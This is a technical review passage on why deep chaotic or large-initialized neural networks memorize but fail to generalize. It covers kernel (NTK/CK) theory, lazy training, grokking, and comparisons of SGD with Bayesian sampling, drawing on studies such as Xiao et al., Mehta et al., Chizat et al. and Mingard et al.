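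This seems to conflict with the finding in *Deep Information Propagation* that networks deeper than about 6ξ_c do not train. The learning rate probably explains much of the difference on the chaotic side. The maximum rate falls as 1/χˡ, so a rate not adjusted for depth would make a deep chaotic network diverge. Xiao and colleagues also cite Philipp, Song and Carbonell, who observed in 2017 that deep tanh networks could train but did not generalize after their conjugate kernel (CK) had lost its dependence on the data.

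### Networks that behave like hash functions

Xiao and colleagues compare deep chaotic networks to hash functions, which give each input a fixed but arbitrary-looking value, so similar inputs get unrelated values. These networks can memorize any set of labels but learn nothing from them about other inputs.

A simpler kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/h), illustrates the idea. Here h sets how far the influence of a training example reaches. If h is tiny, each example affects only its immediate surroundings. The kernel table is then nearly the identity matrix, so any labels are easy to fit, but the prediction for a new input is about zero because the input is too far from every example. Adding depth in the chaotic phase acts like shrinking h, and in the ordered phase it acts like increasing h until all the examples look alike.

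In a very wide erf network with σ_w² = 4 and no biases, a small training step on one seven-bit input also moves the output on an input that differs from it in one bit. The NTK recursion shows that this effect shrinks quickly with depth. With two hidden layers, the second output moves 36% as far as the first, and with ten it moves 1% as far. The prior changes more slowly, since the correlation between the two outputs in a random network is still 0.17 after ten hidden layers.

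For larger datasets, Xiao and colleagues show that the average prediction decays over a depth scale of

ξ* = 1 / ln(χ / f′(c*)).

The two factors come from the two matrices in the mean predictor, Θ and Θ_new. Θ is nearly χˡ times a constant times the identity, so Θ⁻¹ shrinks as χ⁻ˡ. The entries of Θ_new approach a common constant, which cancels when the labels average to zero, and the data-dependent part shrinks as ℓf′(c*)ˡ. In the ordered phase, the data-dependent part of Θ_new also becomes small, but Θ⁻¹ magnifies it by the same factor, so the prediction doesn't vanish at any depth.

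A small prediction is not necessarily a wrong one. The predicted class is the one with the largest output, and dividing all the outputs by a million does not change which is largest. The prediction fails because other terms do not shrink with it. An individual network starts with random outputs f₀, and Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, give its final output on a new input as

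f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ_new Θ⁻¹ (Y − f₀(training inputs)).

When the mean predictor vanishes, only f₀(x) is left, so training has corrected the output on every training input but left the outputs on all other inputs at their random starting values. If the classes are unequal in size, the prediction also includes a term that is the same for every new input. This term shrinks only as χ⁻ˡ, so it eventually outweighs the part of the prediction that depends on the input.

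### Chance accuracy after perfect training

To test the theory, Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks of finite width on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a grid of 20 weight variances and 20 depths. They set each learning rate to a tenth of the theoretical maximum for that network. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy but only about 10% test accuracy, which is what random guessing achieves with ten classes. Zhang and colleagues had obtained the same result by randomizing the labels, but these networks were trained on the correct labels. In the ordered phase, the deeper networks trained poorly, but the networks that did train also generalized.

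The depth at which generalization failed followed ξ*, as predicted. The group ran the same kind of grid on fully connected networks with 16,000 images. They also calculated test accuracy at infinite width from 8,000 images, for depths of 1 to 100, σ_w from 0.1 to 4.9 and nine bias variances. The predicted depth scales held throughout.

Some convolutional networks use global average pooling, which averages the last layer over all positions in the image. Pooling divides the fast-growing diagonal of Θ by the number of positions d, so in the chaotic phase the average prediction is d times larger. Since the prediction still falls exponentially with depth, a network with pooling can be only about ξ* · ln d layers deeper before its average prediction shrinks to the same size. That is about a dozen layers for 1,024 positions and ξ* = 1.7, the value for erf at σ_w² = 4.

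Hayou and colleagues disagree with Xiao and colleagues about why deep chaotic networks fail. They conclude that the NTK approaches a constant matrix in both phases, which would make the training data impossible to fit. But their bound covers only pairs of different inputs, and in the chaotic phase the NTK values that grow are those for each input paired with itself. Xiao and colleagues are therefore right about this case. The experiments by Hayou and colleagues can't settle the question, because Hayou and colleagues count a network as having learned if its test accuracy is well above 10%, which doesn't distinguish failure to train from failure to generalize.

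### The best kernels lie near the edge of chaos

The link between the two phases and accuracy on images goes back to *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), in which Lee, Bahri and colleagues studied predictors that involve no trained network. They computed the CK of infinitely wide networks and used it as the prior in exact Bayesian regression. The prediction is K_new K⁻¹ Y, where K contains the CK values between training inputs, K_new contains those between new and training inputs, and Y contains the training labels. A small noise term is also added to K. They repeated this over a grid of weight and bias variances. Test accuracy was highest along the edge of chaos and fell on both sides, more steeply for deeper kernels.

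Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. All the information about the data lies in the difference between the kernel at a given depth and its limit at infinite depth. That difference shrinks exponentially with depth, except on the edge of chaos, and eventually becomes too small for the computer to represent. This is a weaker kind of failure than the one in a trained network, where the random starting outputs interfere with the useful part of the output.

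The table compares the best tanh kernels with the best tanh networks trained by gradient descent on CIFAR-10. The last column gives χ, calculated from the kernel's weight and bias variances.

| Training images | Trained network | Kernel | Depth of kernel | σ_w², σ_b² of kernel | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33.8% | 37.0% | 50 | 2.97, 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 44.3% | 47.7% | 7 | 3.48, 2.00 | 0.87 |
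| 45,000 | 50.3% | 55.6% | 3 | 3.48, 1.52 | 0.92 |

All three kernels are slightly inside the ordered phase despite their large weight variances, because their bias variances are large too. Their priors are therefore still biased toward simple functions.

These results support the prior-based account in one important respect. The kernel predictor involves no gradient descent, yet it did better than fully connected networks trained with a variant of SGD, so the prior alone was enough to reach that architecture's accuracy. Similarly, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their PAC-Bayes bound on CIFAR-10 was lowest near the phase transition. They also caution that the spread of a trained network's weights is not necessarily the variance of the prior that best models SGD, which leaves some freedom in choosing the prior when applying the account to a trained network.

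### What the kernel results can say about the prior

In a fixed-kernel model, a flat prior and poor generalization are nearly equivalent. If K is a multiple of the identity matrix, P(f) is uniform for the training and test inputs together. The block of K that links new inputs to training inputs is then zero, and so is the prediction K_new K⁻¹ Y. This follows from algebra alone. The NTK is a different kernel, but its recursion uses the CK at every layer, and both lose the relations between inputs as a chaotic network gets deeper. Agreement between the prior and the learned function is therefore expected and is weak evidence about networks that learn features. The experiments by Xiao and colleagues mainly confirm that finite networks can follow the kernel formulas.

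The two kernels differ at intermediate depths because the CK loses its information over ξ_c layers and the NTK over the shorter scale ξ*. For erf at σ_w² = 4, these scales are 6.0 and 1.7 layers. Xiao and colleagues accordingly found that predictions from the CK remain accurate in deeper chaotic networks than predictions from the NTK. Generalization in their trained networks followed ξ*. Some networks therefore fail at depths where a Bayesian learner with the same prior would still generalize, so gradient descent adds to the harm. This may partly explain why the Boolean networks with σ_w = 8 did worse than the estimated strength of their prior implied, although those networks were narrow and used a different loss.

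A defender of the account could replace the CK with the NTK. Mingard and colleagues treat the two as near substitutes and mention work in which the NTK tightened some of the bounds on generalization error. But the covariance of a random network's outputs is the CK, so with the NTK, P(f) would no longer be the probability that a randomly drawn network computes f. The account would also include part of the training algorithm in what it calls the prior. Mingard and colleagues also report earlier evidence that SGD and Bayesian sampling select functions with similar probabilities on several image and text datasets, but that evidence comes from networks with typical initial settings, not from the chaotic phase, where the CK and NTK differ most.

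Real networks can also succeed where the fixed kernel fails. Hayou and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST both with ordinary SGD and with the linear approximation that the NTK describes:

| Hidden and output layers | Training method | Started on the edge of chaos | Started elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | NTK | learns | learns |
| 3 | SGD | learns | learns |
| 30 | NTK | learns | fails |
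| 30 | SGD | learns | fails |
| 300 | NTK | fails | fails |
| 300 | SGD | learns | fails |

At 300 layers, the kernel approximation stayed at about 10% accuracy from every starting point, while SGD still learned when it started at the edge of chaos. The kernel therefore underestimates what gradient descent can do with a very deep network. When SGD started off the edge, in either phase, it did no better than the kernel at any of these depths.

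The theory also assumes that width goes to infinity before depth does. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) points out that the results for the three phases do not apply to networks whose depth is comparable to their width. A network with ten layers of 200 neurons is some way from that regime, and one with ten layers of 40 is closer. According to *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020), NTK theory breaks down for deep finite networks in the chaotic phase, while those in the ordered phase follow the theory but become untrainable as depth grows.

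The image networks that Mingard and colleagues trained are more informative than the kernel experiments, though the theory for them is less exact, because their weights were free to move far from their starting values. Training could in principle have learned useful features from a chaotic start. It did not do so well enough to close the gap, but it used only 1,000 or 5,000 images and stopped at the first perfect fit. That left little time and data for feature learning, which Mingard and colleagues expect to matter most on large datasets.

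## Memorization caused by the scale of the initial weights

Large initial weights can flatten a network's prior, make its outputs at initialization large, and keep its weights almost fixed during training. Any of these effects might lead the network to memorize its training data. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur, 2020) varies the scale of a single layer under several activation functions, which helps to tell the effects apart.

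### Sine and ReLU networks on three image datasets

Their main network has one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and no biases:

z(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x)

The code released as *extreme memorization* draws the first-layer weights W₁ from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10, and leaves the second layer at a common default. It does not apply the usual division by the square root of the preceding layer's width. A CIFAR image has 3,072 input values, so σ_w, the equivalent scale before that division, is about 55σ and runs from 0.06 to 550. The default for this layer would be σ = 0.022.

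The group trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same number of photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN, which has 73,257 training images of house numbers. They used plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay, and in most cases trained until the network labelled every training image correctly.

When the initial weight scale σ was large, networks with sine activations reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy fell to the level of random guessing on all three datasets (10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100). Mehta and colleagues call this combination extreme memorization. ReLU networks also reached 100% training accuracy. Their test accuracy fell as σ grew but levelled off above chance. Four-layer networks behaved similarly.

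### How one sine layer separates similar images

The sine result follows from the kernel of the hidden layer. If each neuron also has a random bias between 0 and 2π, the average inner product between the hidden outputs on two images is proportional to

exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖² / 2),

which is a Gaussian kernel of width 1/σ. Suppose that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and that two images typically differ by 0.3 per pixel, so that ‖x − x′‖² is about 276. The kernel's value for the pair is 0.99 at σ = 0.01, 0.25 at σ = 0.1 and about 10⁻⁶⁰ at σ = 1.

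The networks in the experiment had no biases. Mehta and colleagues state a bound of the same form for that case, but it fails for opposite inputs, because sine is an odd function. The exact average per neuron is

½ [exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2) − exp(−σ²‖x + x′‖²/2)].

When all pixel values are nonnegative, the second term is never larger than the first and the bound holds.

Sine keeps oscillating as its input grows, so one layer with large weights is enough to make the outputs on different images nearly independent. The prior over labels is then close to uniform, and the prior-based account predicts chance accuracy. A tanh layer cannot separate inputs this sharply, so a tanh network needs many layers to reach a flat prior.

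A poor learning rate could have produced the same failure, since large weights need larger steps to change by the same proportion. Mehta and colleagues therefore varied only the first layer's learning rate. At σ = 1, the network memorized over a wide range of rates, and beyond that range it stopped fitting the training data.

### Gradient alignment

Mehta and colleagues explain memorization through the gradients of individual examples. If the gradients of two images are orthogonal, a training step that improves the prediction on one does nothing for the other. For the n_c training examples of class c, with gradients g₁, g₂ and so on, they define

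Ω_c = n_c Σ_{i≠j} g_i · g_j / [(n_c − 1)(Σ_i ‖g_i‖)²]

and average Ω_c over the classes. This is the mean inner product of two different gradients divided by the square of their mean length. It equals 1 when all the gradients are identical and 0 when they are orthogonal. Two gradients of lengths 1 and 3 at an angle of 60 degrees have an inner product of 1.5 and a mean length of 2, so Ω is 0.375. Their cosine is 0.5, and it would stay at 0.5 if the shorter gradient shrank almost to nothing, which is why the group did not use cosines. The sum over pairs is also cheap to compute, because it equals ‖Σg_i‖² − Σ‖g_i‖².

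Putting the hidden-layer outputs φ(W₁x) in place of the gradients gives a second measure, representation alignment, which needs no gradients at all.

Alignment and test accuracy both fell on all three datasets as σ increased. Representation alignment also rose with accuracy from the two-layer network to a small convolutional network, and again to the much larger ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Shuffling the training labels lowered representation alignment. When σ is already very small, reducing it further still raises representation alignment but no longer improves generalization.

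The measure is not fully neutral between explanations, because it is built from the same quantities as the kernels. In a network with one output, g_i · g_j is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) entry for the two images multiplied by the slopes of the loss on each. Inner products of the hidden outputs are, up to a constant, entries of the conjugate kernel (CK), which determines the prior. Low alignment in an untrained sine network is therefore a sign of a flat prior, and the correlation between alignment and accuracy can't show whether the prior or the gradients cause the low accuracy.

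Representation alignment is more informative for ReLU networks because changing σ only rescales the hidden outputs, which leaves alignment at the start of training unchanged. Mehta and colleagues found lower alignment at large σ, so the difference must arise during training.

### The difficulty posed by ReLU networks

Rescaling W₁ in a ReLU network without biases leaves its prior P(f) unchanged, so the posterior P(f | S) is the same at σ = 0.001 as at σ = 10. The trained networks still generalize differently, so training cannot reproduce the posterior at every scale. Something other than the prior must cause the difference, as in the squared-error runs on Boolean data.

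Mehta and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss function, which depends on the scale of the outputs. With cross-entropy, the gradient for the output of class i is p_i − y_i, where p_i is the probability the network assigns to class i and y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. When the outputs are tiny, every p_i is about 0.1 on a ten-class problem, so all images of a class produce nearly the same gradient at the output. When the outputs are huge, the network puts nearly all its probability on one class. The gradient is then about −1 for the correct class and +1 for the guessed class if the guess is wrong, and about zero for every class if it is right.

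If the guesses on different images are unrelated, the alignment of these output gradients falls from 1 to 5/9. Random ReLU networks tend to guess the same class for many images, which keeps the alignment higher. This loss of alignment is small compared with that in a sine network, whose hidden outputs become orthogonal.

Scale also changes which layer learns. If W₁ is multiplied by a and the gradient at the output stays the same, one step of gradient descent on W₂ moves the output a² times as far, while the step on W₁ moves it only as far as before. At large σ, nearly all the learning therefore happens in the last layer, on top of random features, and the relevant kernel is the CK. The shape of the ReLU kernel does not depend on σ, which probably explains why test accuracy levels off instead of falling to chance. The factor a² is also consistent with the squared-error runs, where training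 diverged so easily that the group could only double σ between settings instead of multiplying it by ten.

The group suggests correcting the loss, for instance by dividing the outputs by a temperature that grows with σ before computing the probabilities. This would restore the initial gradients at the output, but the first layer would still learn a² times more slowly relative to its size.

### What defenders of the account can reply

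The two activation functions differ in a way that supports this explanation. A sine stays between −1 and 1, so the sine network's random outputs have a standard deviation of at most about 1, however large σ is. The ReLU network's outputs grow in proportion to σ, by a factor of 10,000 over the sweep.

| As σ grows | Sine network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over labels | becomes nearly uniform | does not change |
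| Size of random outputs | stays below about 1 | grows in proportion to σ |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | falls to chance | falls, then levels off above chance |

The complete failure occurred when the prior changed and the outputs stayed small, while large outputs with an unchanged prior did less harm. Networks with a fixed prior also held up much better under cross-entropy in the tanh and ReLU comparison on Boolean data. That ReLU result is milder than the one on images, possibly because the optimizers differed. Mingard and colleagues used Adam in those runs, while Mehta and colleagues used plain SGD, which Das and colleagues found more sensitive to the initial scale.

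A defender can also limit what the account claims. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why overparameterized networks generalize at all from how to improve one that already does, and they offer the prior as an answer to the first question. A defender could then say that the ReLU drop belongs to the second, because the network still does better than chance. The distinction is reasonable, but the boundary needs to be fixed in advance. Otherwise a defender could assign any loss of accuracy short of total failure to the second question.

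### Lazy training as a rival explanation

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) gave the standard account of lazy training. If a network's output is multiplied by a large number α, training has to change the unscaled output by only 1/α to change the scaled output by 1, so the weights need to move only about 1/α as far. The network is almost linear in its weights over such a short distance, and it can fit the data while its features stay close to their random initial values.

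Their criterion makes this more exact. Let h(w) be the network's outputs, y the labels, and Dh and D²h the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. With squared error, training is lazy if

κ = ‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1 at the initial weights w₀. Scaling the output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so the ratio of derivatives shrinks as 1/α. But the first factor grows with α if the random outputs do, and then κ levels off. What makes training lazy is a high sensitivity to the weights, and large random outputs are a separate matter. Chizat and colleagues therefore cancelled them. In their two-layer networks, the second half of the neurons copied the input weights of the first half and had opposite output weights, so the initial output was exactly zero.

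They trained 50 ReLU neurons of this kind on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, with labels generated by another network with three neurons. Test loss rose with the initial variance until it matched that of the linearized model, and the lazy networks still did worse when training was stopped at the best moment. Feature learning explains the difference. The prior over labels cannot explain it because rescaling does not affect that prior, and a leftover random output cannot because the design removed it.

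In convolutional networks the damage looks different. Chizat and colleagues trained wide versions of two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with α = 10⁷:

| Network | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | normal | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11 | lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | normal | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet | lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

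The lazy networks did about as well on new images as on the training images, so they did not memorize. They failed to fit the training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned linearized model. Laziness alone therefore does not produce perfect training accuracy with chance test accuracy.

Lazy training does not always hurt generalization. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) varied α over eleven orders of magnitude, always subtracting the initial output, and trained on 10,000 images in two classes. Fully connected networks generally did better with lazy training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets. The advantage disappeared when MNIST was reduced to its ten main directions of variation, and a convolutional network did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10. Chizat and colleagues had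 designed a task with three hidden features, which favours a network that can find them. Mehta and colleagues trained fully connected networks on ordinary images, so the lack of feature learning may have harmed them little.

### Random outputs that remain after training

Geiger and colleagues also trained networks without subtracting the initial output. This made no difference at small α, but the test error was much higher at large α. According to Hayou and colleagues' formula for the trained output, this happens because part of the random initial output remains on new inputs.

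For kernel-like training, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, calculated how much error is added by the part of the initial function that remains after training. Averaged over random initializations, the squared error is the sum of two terms. The first is the squared error of a network whose initial output is zero. The second is the squared error the network would make in reconstructing its initial function from that function's values at the training inputs. Multiplying the initial output by 10 multiplies the second term by 100.

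Suppose the zero-start network outputs 0.5 on a new image whose label is +1, and the part of the initial output that remains after training has a standard deviation of 0.3. The combined output would have the wrong sign, and the image would be misclassified, about 5% of the time. If the random outputs were ten times as large, this would happen about 43% of the time, even though the network would have learned just as much from the labels.

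Zhang and colleagues remove the term by training the difference of two copies of the network that start from the same weights:

(√2/2) · [h(x, θ) − h(x, θ′)], with θ = θ′ at the start.

The initial output is then zero, and the factor √2/2 leaves the NTK unchanged. Chizat and Bach had proposed duplicating only the neurons of the last layer, which also makes the initial output zero but removes the earlier layers' contribution to the kernel.

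In a regression on Boston house prices, with 400 training examples and 100,000 ReLU neurons, the change made the test error much smaller. In a network with four hidden layers of 400 neurons, trained on MNIST with cross-entropy and Adam, it brought training and test accuracy above 90% after one pass through the data, though the theory does not cover cross-entropy. The advantage was greatest early in training, which matters for experiments that stop at the first perfect fit, as those on Boolean functions and images did.

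### Delayed generalization

Recent work suggests that a network that has memorized its data can still learn to generalize. In grokking, which Power and colleagues discovered in 2022 on modular arithmetic, a network fits its training set quickly but begins to generalize only much later. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) explains the delay as a lazy phase followed by feature learning, and *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives the same account of many cases. It adds that networks with large initial weights need regularization, such as weight decay, to make this transition, and that the transition is slow when regularization is weak. However, two earlier groups saw grokking without any regularization.

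*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that the weight norm shrank to a median of 0.42 times its earlier value between memorization and the start of generalization. It also reported that the delay between the two scales with weight decay λ as λ^−0.64, so doubling λ shortens the delay by about a third. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal role of the weight norm unresolved, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) lists several other conditions that earlier work had connected with the delay, including output scale, dataset size and how well the initial kernel suits the task.

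Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, found that the initial scale also determines whether a transformer, the type of network used in language models, learns the separate steps of a composite rule or only memorizes which inputs go with which outputs.

Mehta and colleagues used no weight decay and stopped most runs at perfect training accuracy, so their networks had little chance to undergo a late transition. Their results show what a network has learned when it first fits the data.

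### An experiment with separate controls

The tanh experiments on Boolean functions changed the prior and the output scale together. In an infinitely wide tanh network with ten hidden layers and no biases, random outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.2 at σ_w = 1 and 7.6 at σ_w = 8. To separate the effects, one can train

F(x) = α [f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)],

the model that Geiger and colleagues used, on a tanh network. Here σ_w in the hidden layers sets the prior, α sets how lazy the training is, and the subtraction removes the random output. As *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* points out, the learning rate has to scale as 1/α². Otherwise networks with large α take steps that are too big, and those with small α train too slowly.

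The subtraction does not change the prior over the signs of the network's outputs. If we draw new weights w independently of w₀, F is the difference of two random functions. In a wide network, this difference has twice the covariance of one random function, but its signs have the same probabilities for any α.

| Hidden σ_w | α | If the prior is the main cause | If lazy training is the main cause |
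|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | generalizes | generalizes |
| 1 | large | generalizes | fails |
| 8 | small | fails | generalizes |
| 8 | large | fails | fails |

Repeating the four runs without the subtraction would show how much harm the random outputs add. The results should also include training accuracy, since lazy convolutional networks failed to fit their data.

Existing results mainly concern the first two rows. Chizat et al., Geiger et al. and Zhang et al. ran their controls on networks with ReLU or smoothed ReLU activations, and the fully connected ones often generalized well when lazy. The third row is the most informative because its networks start with a flat prior but can still learn features. If such a network fails even though its outputs are controlled and its weights can move, neither rival explanation accounts for the failure.

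## Whether training erases the initial prior

A network with a flat prior can generalize only if training adds a preference for simple functions. The eigenvalue calculations describe networks before training, so they can't show whether this happens. Some researchers have compared trained networks with random ones that fit the same data. Others have measured how much training changes a network's kernel, or how much the trained network still depends on its initial weights.

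### A million trained networks and a million Bayesian samples

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training networks of ordinary size reproduces the Bayesian posterior P(f | S), as the prior-based account assumes. For each function f, they compared this probability with the share of trained networks that compute f.

Their main experiment trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even from odd on 10,000 MNIST digits. They defined a function by its labels on 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰ functions (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) fit the training set. They trained a million networks from random weights, stopped each one after the first epoch that ended with no training errors, and counted how often each set of 100 labels came up. For the Bayesian comparison, they treated the labels as targets of +1 and −1, used the conjugate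 kernel (CK) to compute the Gaussian distribution of the outputs on the test images, and took the signs of a million samples.

The trained networks and the Bayesian samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A function's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average function that fits the data has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A few dozen functions accounted for 90% of each sample. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Bayesian samples 1.61%.

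The agreement amounts to fewer than 913 independent facts. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly a product of 100 numbers, one for each image. If networks mislabel one image 30% of the time and another 20% of the time, they mislabel both about 6% of the time. The experiment therefore establishes that trained networks mislabel each image about as often as Bayesian samples do.

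The group repeated the comparison with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, an LSTM (a network that reads text one word at a time) on film reviews, and a small network on measurements of the ionosphere. The correlation ranged from fairly strong to very strong. It was weaker with cross-entropy loss, possibly because the Bayesian calculation then needs a further approximation.

They also sampled from the distribution that the neural tangent kernel (NTK) predicts for trained networks. On the digits, the sampled functions covered only 65.8% of the trained networks by probability. The CK described the trained networks better here, which counts against the suggestion that a defender of the account could replace the CK with the NTK. The group suspects the NTK did worse because it assumes infinitely small training steps.

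The optimizer still had an effect. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average error on the digits was 1.13% at a batch size of 32, 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 reduced the error to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order, which is fair compared with the 50% error of an unbiased learner. But the error more than doubled between batch sizes 32 and 512, even though the prior was the same in all these runs.

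None of the fully connected or convolutional networks in these comparisons could have had a flat prior, because they use ReLU, which does not drive inputs apart at any weight variance. The LSTM has S-shaped activations inside its cells, but it was run in the main experiments at the default settings of the Keras library. Those experiments varied the optimizer, batch size and learning rate, but not the initial weight variance. The study is therefore good evidence that training preserves a strong bias, but it does not show what training does to a weak one.

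### The agreement loosens when the bias is weaker

Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by comparing the volume of weight settings that compute f, which determines P(f), with the volume of starting points from which training arrives at f. The two volumes need not be equal, but if the first varies enormously from function to function, the second should roughly follow it. For example, if gradient descent distorts the relative probabilities of functions by factors of up to ten, the same functions still dominate when those probabilities span thirty orders of magnitude. If all the probabilities are equal, the distortion alone determines the outcome.

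The agreement weakened in one of their experiments, where they replaced 20% of the MNIST training labels with random ones, which makes the posterior less concentrated. On 50 test images, the average error was 5.8% for the Bayesian samples and 13.4% for the trained networks. The functions that both methods found covered 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks, so most training runs ended on functions that the Bayesian sampler did not produce.

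By the same reasoning, the close match in biased networks does not guarantee one in chaotic networks, whose functions have more nearly equal probabilities. Training did worse than the posterior on the corrupted labels. But a Bayesian learner with a completely flat prior already performs at chance, so if gradient descent introduced a consistent preference, training would probably do better than chance. Later Boolean experiments by the same group found little sign of such an improvement, since networks trained at σ_w = 8 roughly matched the Bayesian prediction.

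### Counting networks with two-valued weights

The Bayesian side of that comparison relies on a formula for infinitely wide networks. Pakman and colleagues instead estimated directly how many weight settings of a finite network fit the data and how well each generalizes. They restricted every weight to −1 or +1, so a network with N weights has exactly 2ᴺ settings. Their smallest network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A second had an extra convolutional layer, and a third had twice as many neurons in its hidden fully connected layer.

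Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The group estimated it with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. The algorithm takes a random walk through the settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and accepts a move from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)).

Moves into crowded combinations are therefore less likely to succeed. Since g is unknown, the algorithm starts with a guess of 1 everywhere and multiplies the entry for the current combination by a factor of 2.718 at each step. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the algorithm replaces the factor with its square root and starts a new round, repeating this until the factor is almost exactly 1. The longest run took 645 hours. To keep the problem manageable, the search covered only settings with at most five training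 errors and a range of test accuracies about ten points wide.

The peak of g among the settings that fit all the training data gives the test accuracy of a typical random solution. For the smallest network, the table compares it with gradient descent on the full training set:

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
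| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Random guessing would give 10%, so the architecture alone accounts for much of the performance, and for a larger share as the data grow.

The trend looks weaker when measured in errors. With 30 MNIST images, the typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Random solutions were worse in all 36 comparisons across networks, datasets and training methods, and with 600 images they trailed by 5 to 14 points. The two methods' results may converge with more training images, as the close match with 10,000 digits suggests, but these experiments used far fewer.

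The "random" columns measure what this network's prior can do without training, but only for one prior. Because the network uses ReLU without biases, larger weights would not change that prior. With tanh instead of ReLU and an adjustable factor multiplying the weights, the same method could measure typical random solutions in the chaotic phase, though this would take considerable compute.

### Kernels that change during training

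A chaotic network could escape its initial prior if training changed how it represents the inputs. In very wide networks the NTK stays fixed, so this does not happen, and a deep chaotic network keeps its random starting outputs on new inputs. In *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020) tested whether the kernel also stays fixed at finite width. They trained tanh and ReLU networks 256 neurons wide on 128 MNIST images, using gradient descent on squared error with the same small learning rate for all networks. They then divided the size of the change in the NTK table during training by the size of the original table.

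In the ordered phase, the kernel changed little at every depth, but many networks with 20 layers could no longer reach a low training loss. In the chaotic phase, the change was large and grew with depth. Near the boundary between the phases, it was larger than in the ordered phase but well below the size of the kernel itself. Networks that took more steps to train mostly changed their kernels less, so longer training alone does not explain the large changes in the chaotic phase.

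A large change in the kernel is not necessarily useful. If training doubled every entry in the kernel, this measure would record a 100% change, but the fixed-kernel prediction Θ_new Θ⁻¹ Y would stay the same because the factor of two cancels. The experiment also tracked training loss, not performance on new images. Seleznova and Kutyniok write that NTK theory can explain why shallow, wide chaotic networks generalize poorly, but that deeper ones may behave very differently and need more investigation.

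Their follow-up, *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, analyses ReLU networks whose depth is comparable to their width. Even before training, the NTK of such a network can vary a great deal from one random start to the next. If λ is the number of layers divided by the width, then for σ_w² above 2 and no biases,

E[Θ²] / E[Θ]² → (e^(5λ) / 2λ) · [1 − (1 − e^(−4λ)) / 4λ],

where Θ is the kernel value of an input with itself. A ratio of 1 would mean that every random start gives the same kernel. With ten hidden layers the formula gives about 1.2 at width 200, so the standard deviation is about half the mean. At width 40 it gives 2.8, and the standard deviation exceeds the mean. In the ordered phase the ratio tends to 1.

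If σ_w² is above 2 and the learning rate is constant, the relative change in the kernel after a single step of gradient descent also grows without bound as depth and width go to infinity. Making the learning rate proportional to (σ_w²/2)⁻ᴸ, where L is the depth, keeps this change finite. In the ordered phase, the relative change tends to zero. Seleznova and Kutyniok add that a deep network with σ_w² above 2 trains lazily only with an output multiplier that grows exponentially with depth.

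A rival explanation is that networks with large initial weights fail because their weights hardly move during training (lazy training). Deep, narrow networks seem to be the least likely to train lazily, and the chaotic tanh networks on MNIST changed their kernels a great deal. The tanh networks in the Boolean experiments had ten layers of only 40 neurons, so they probably did not train lazily either, yet they still generalized poorly at σ_w = 8. Poor generalization without lazy training would be the most informative case in the design that controls the prior and laziness separately. But the inference is indirect, because nobody has reported how much the kernels of the Boolean networks changed.

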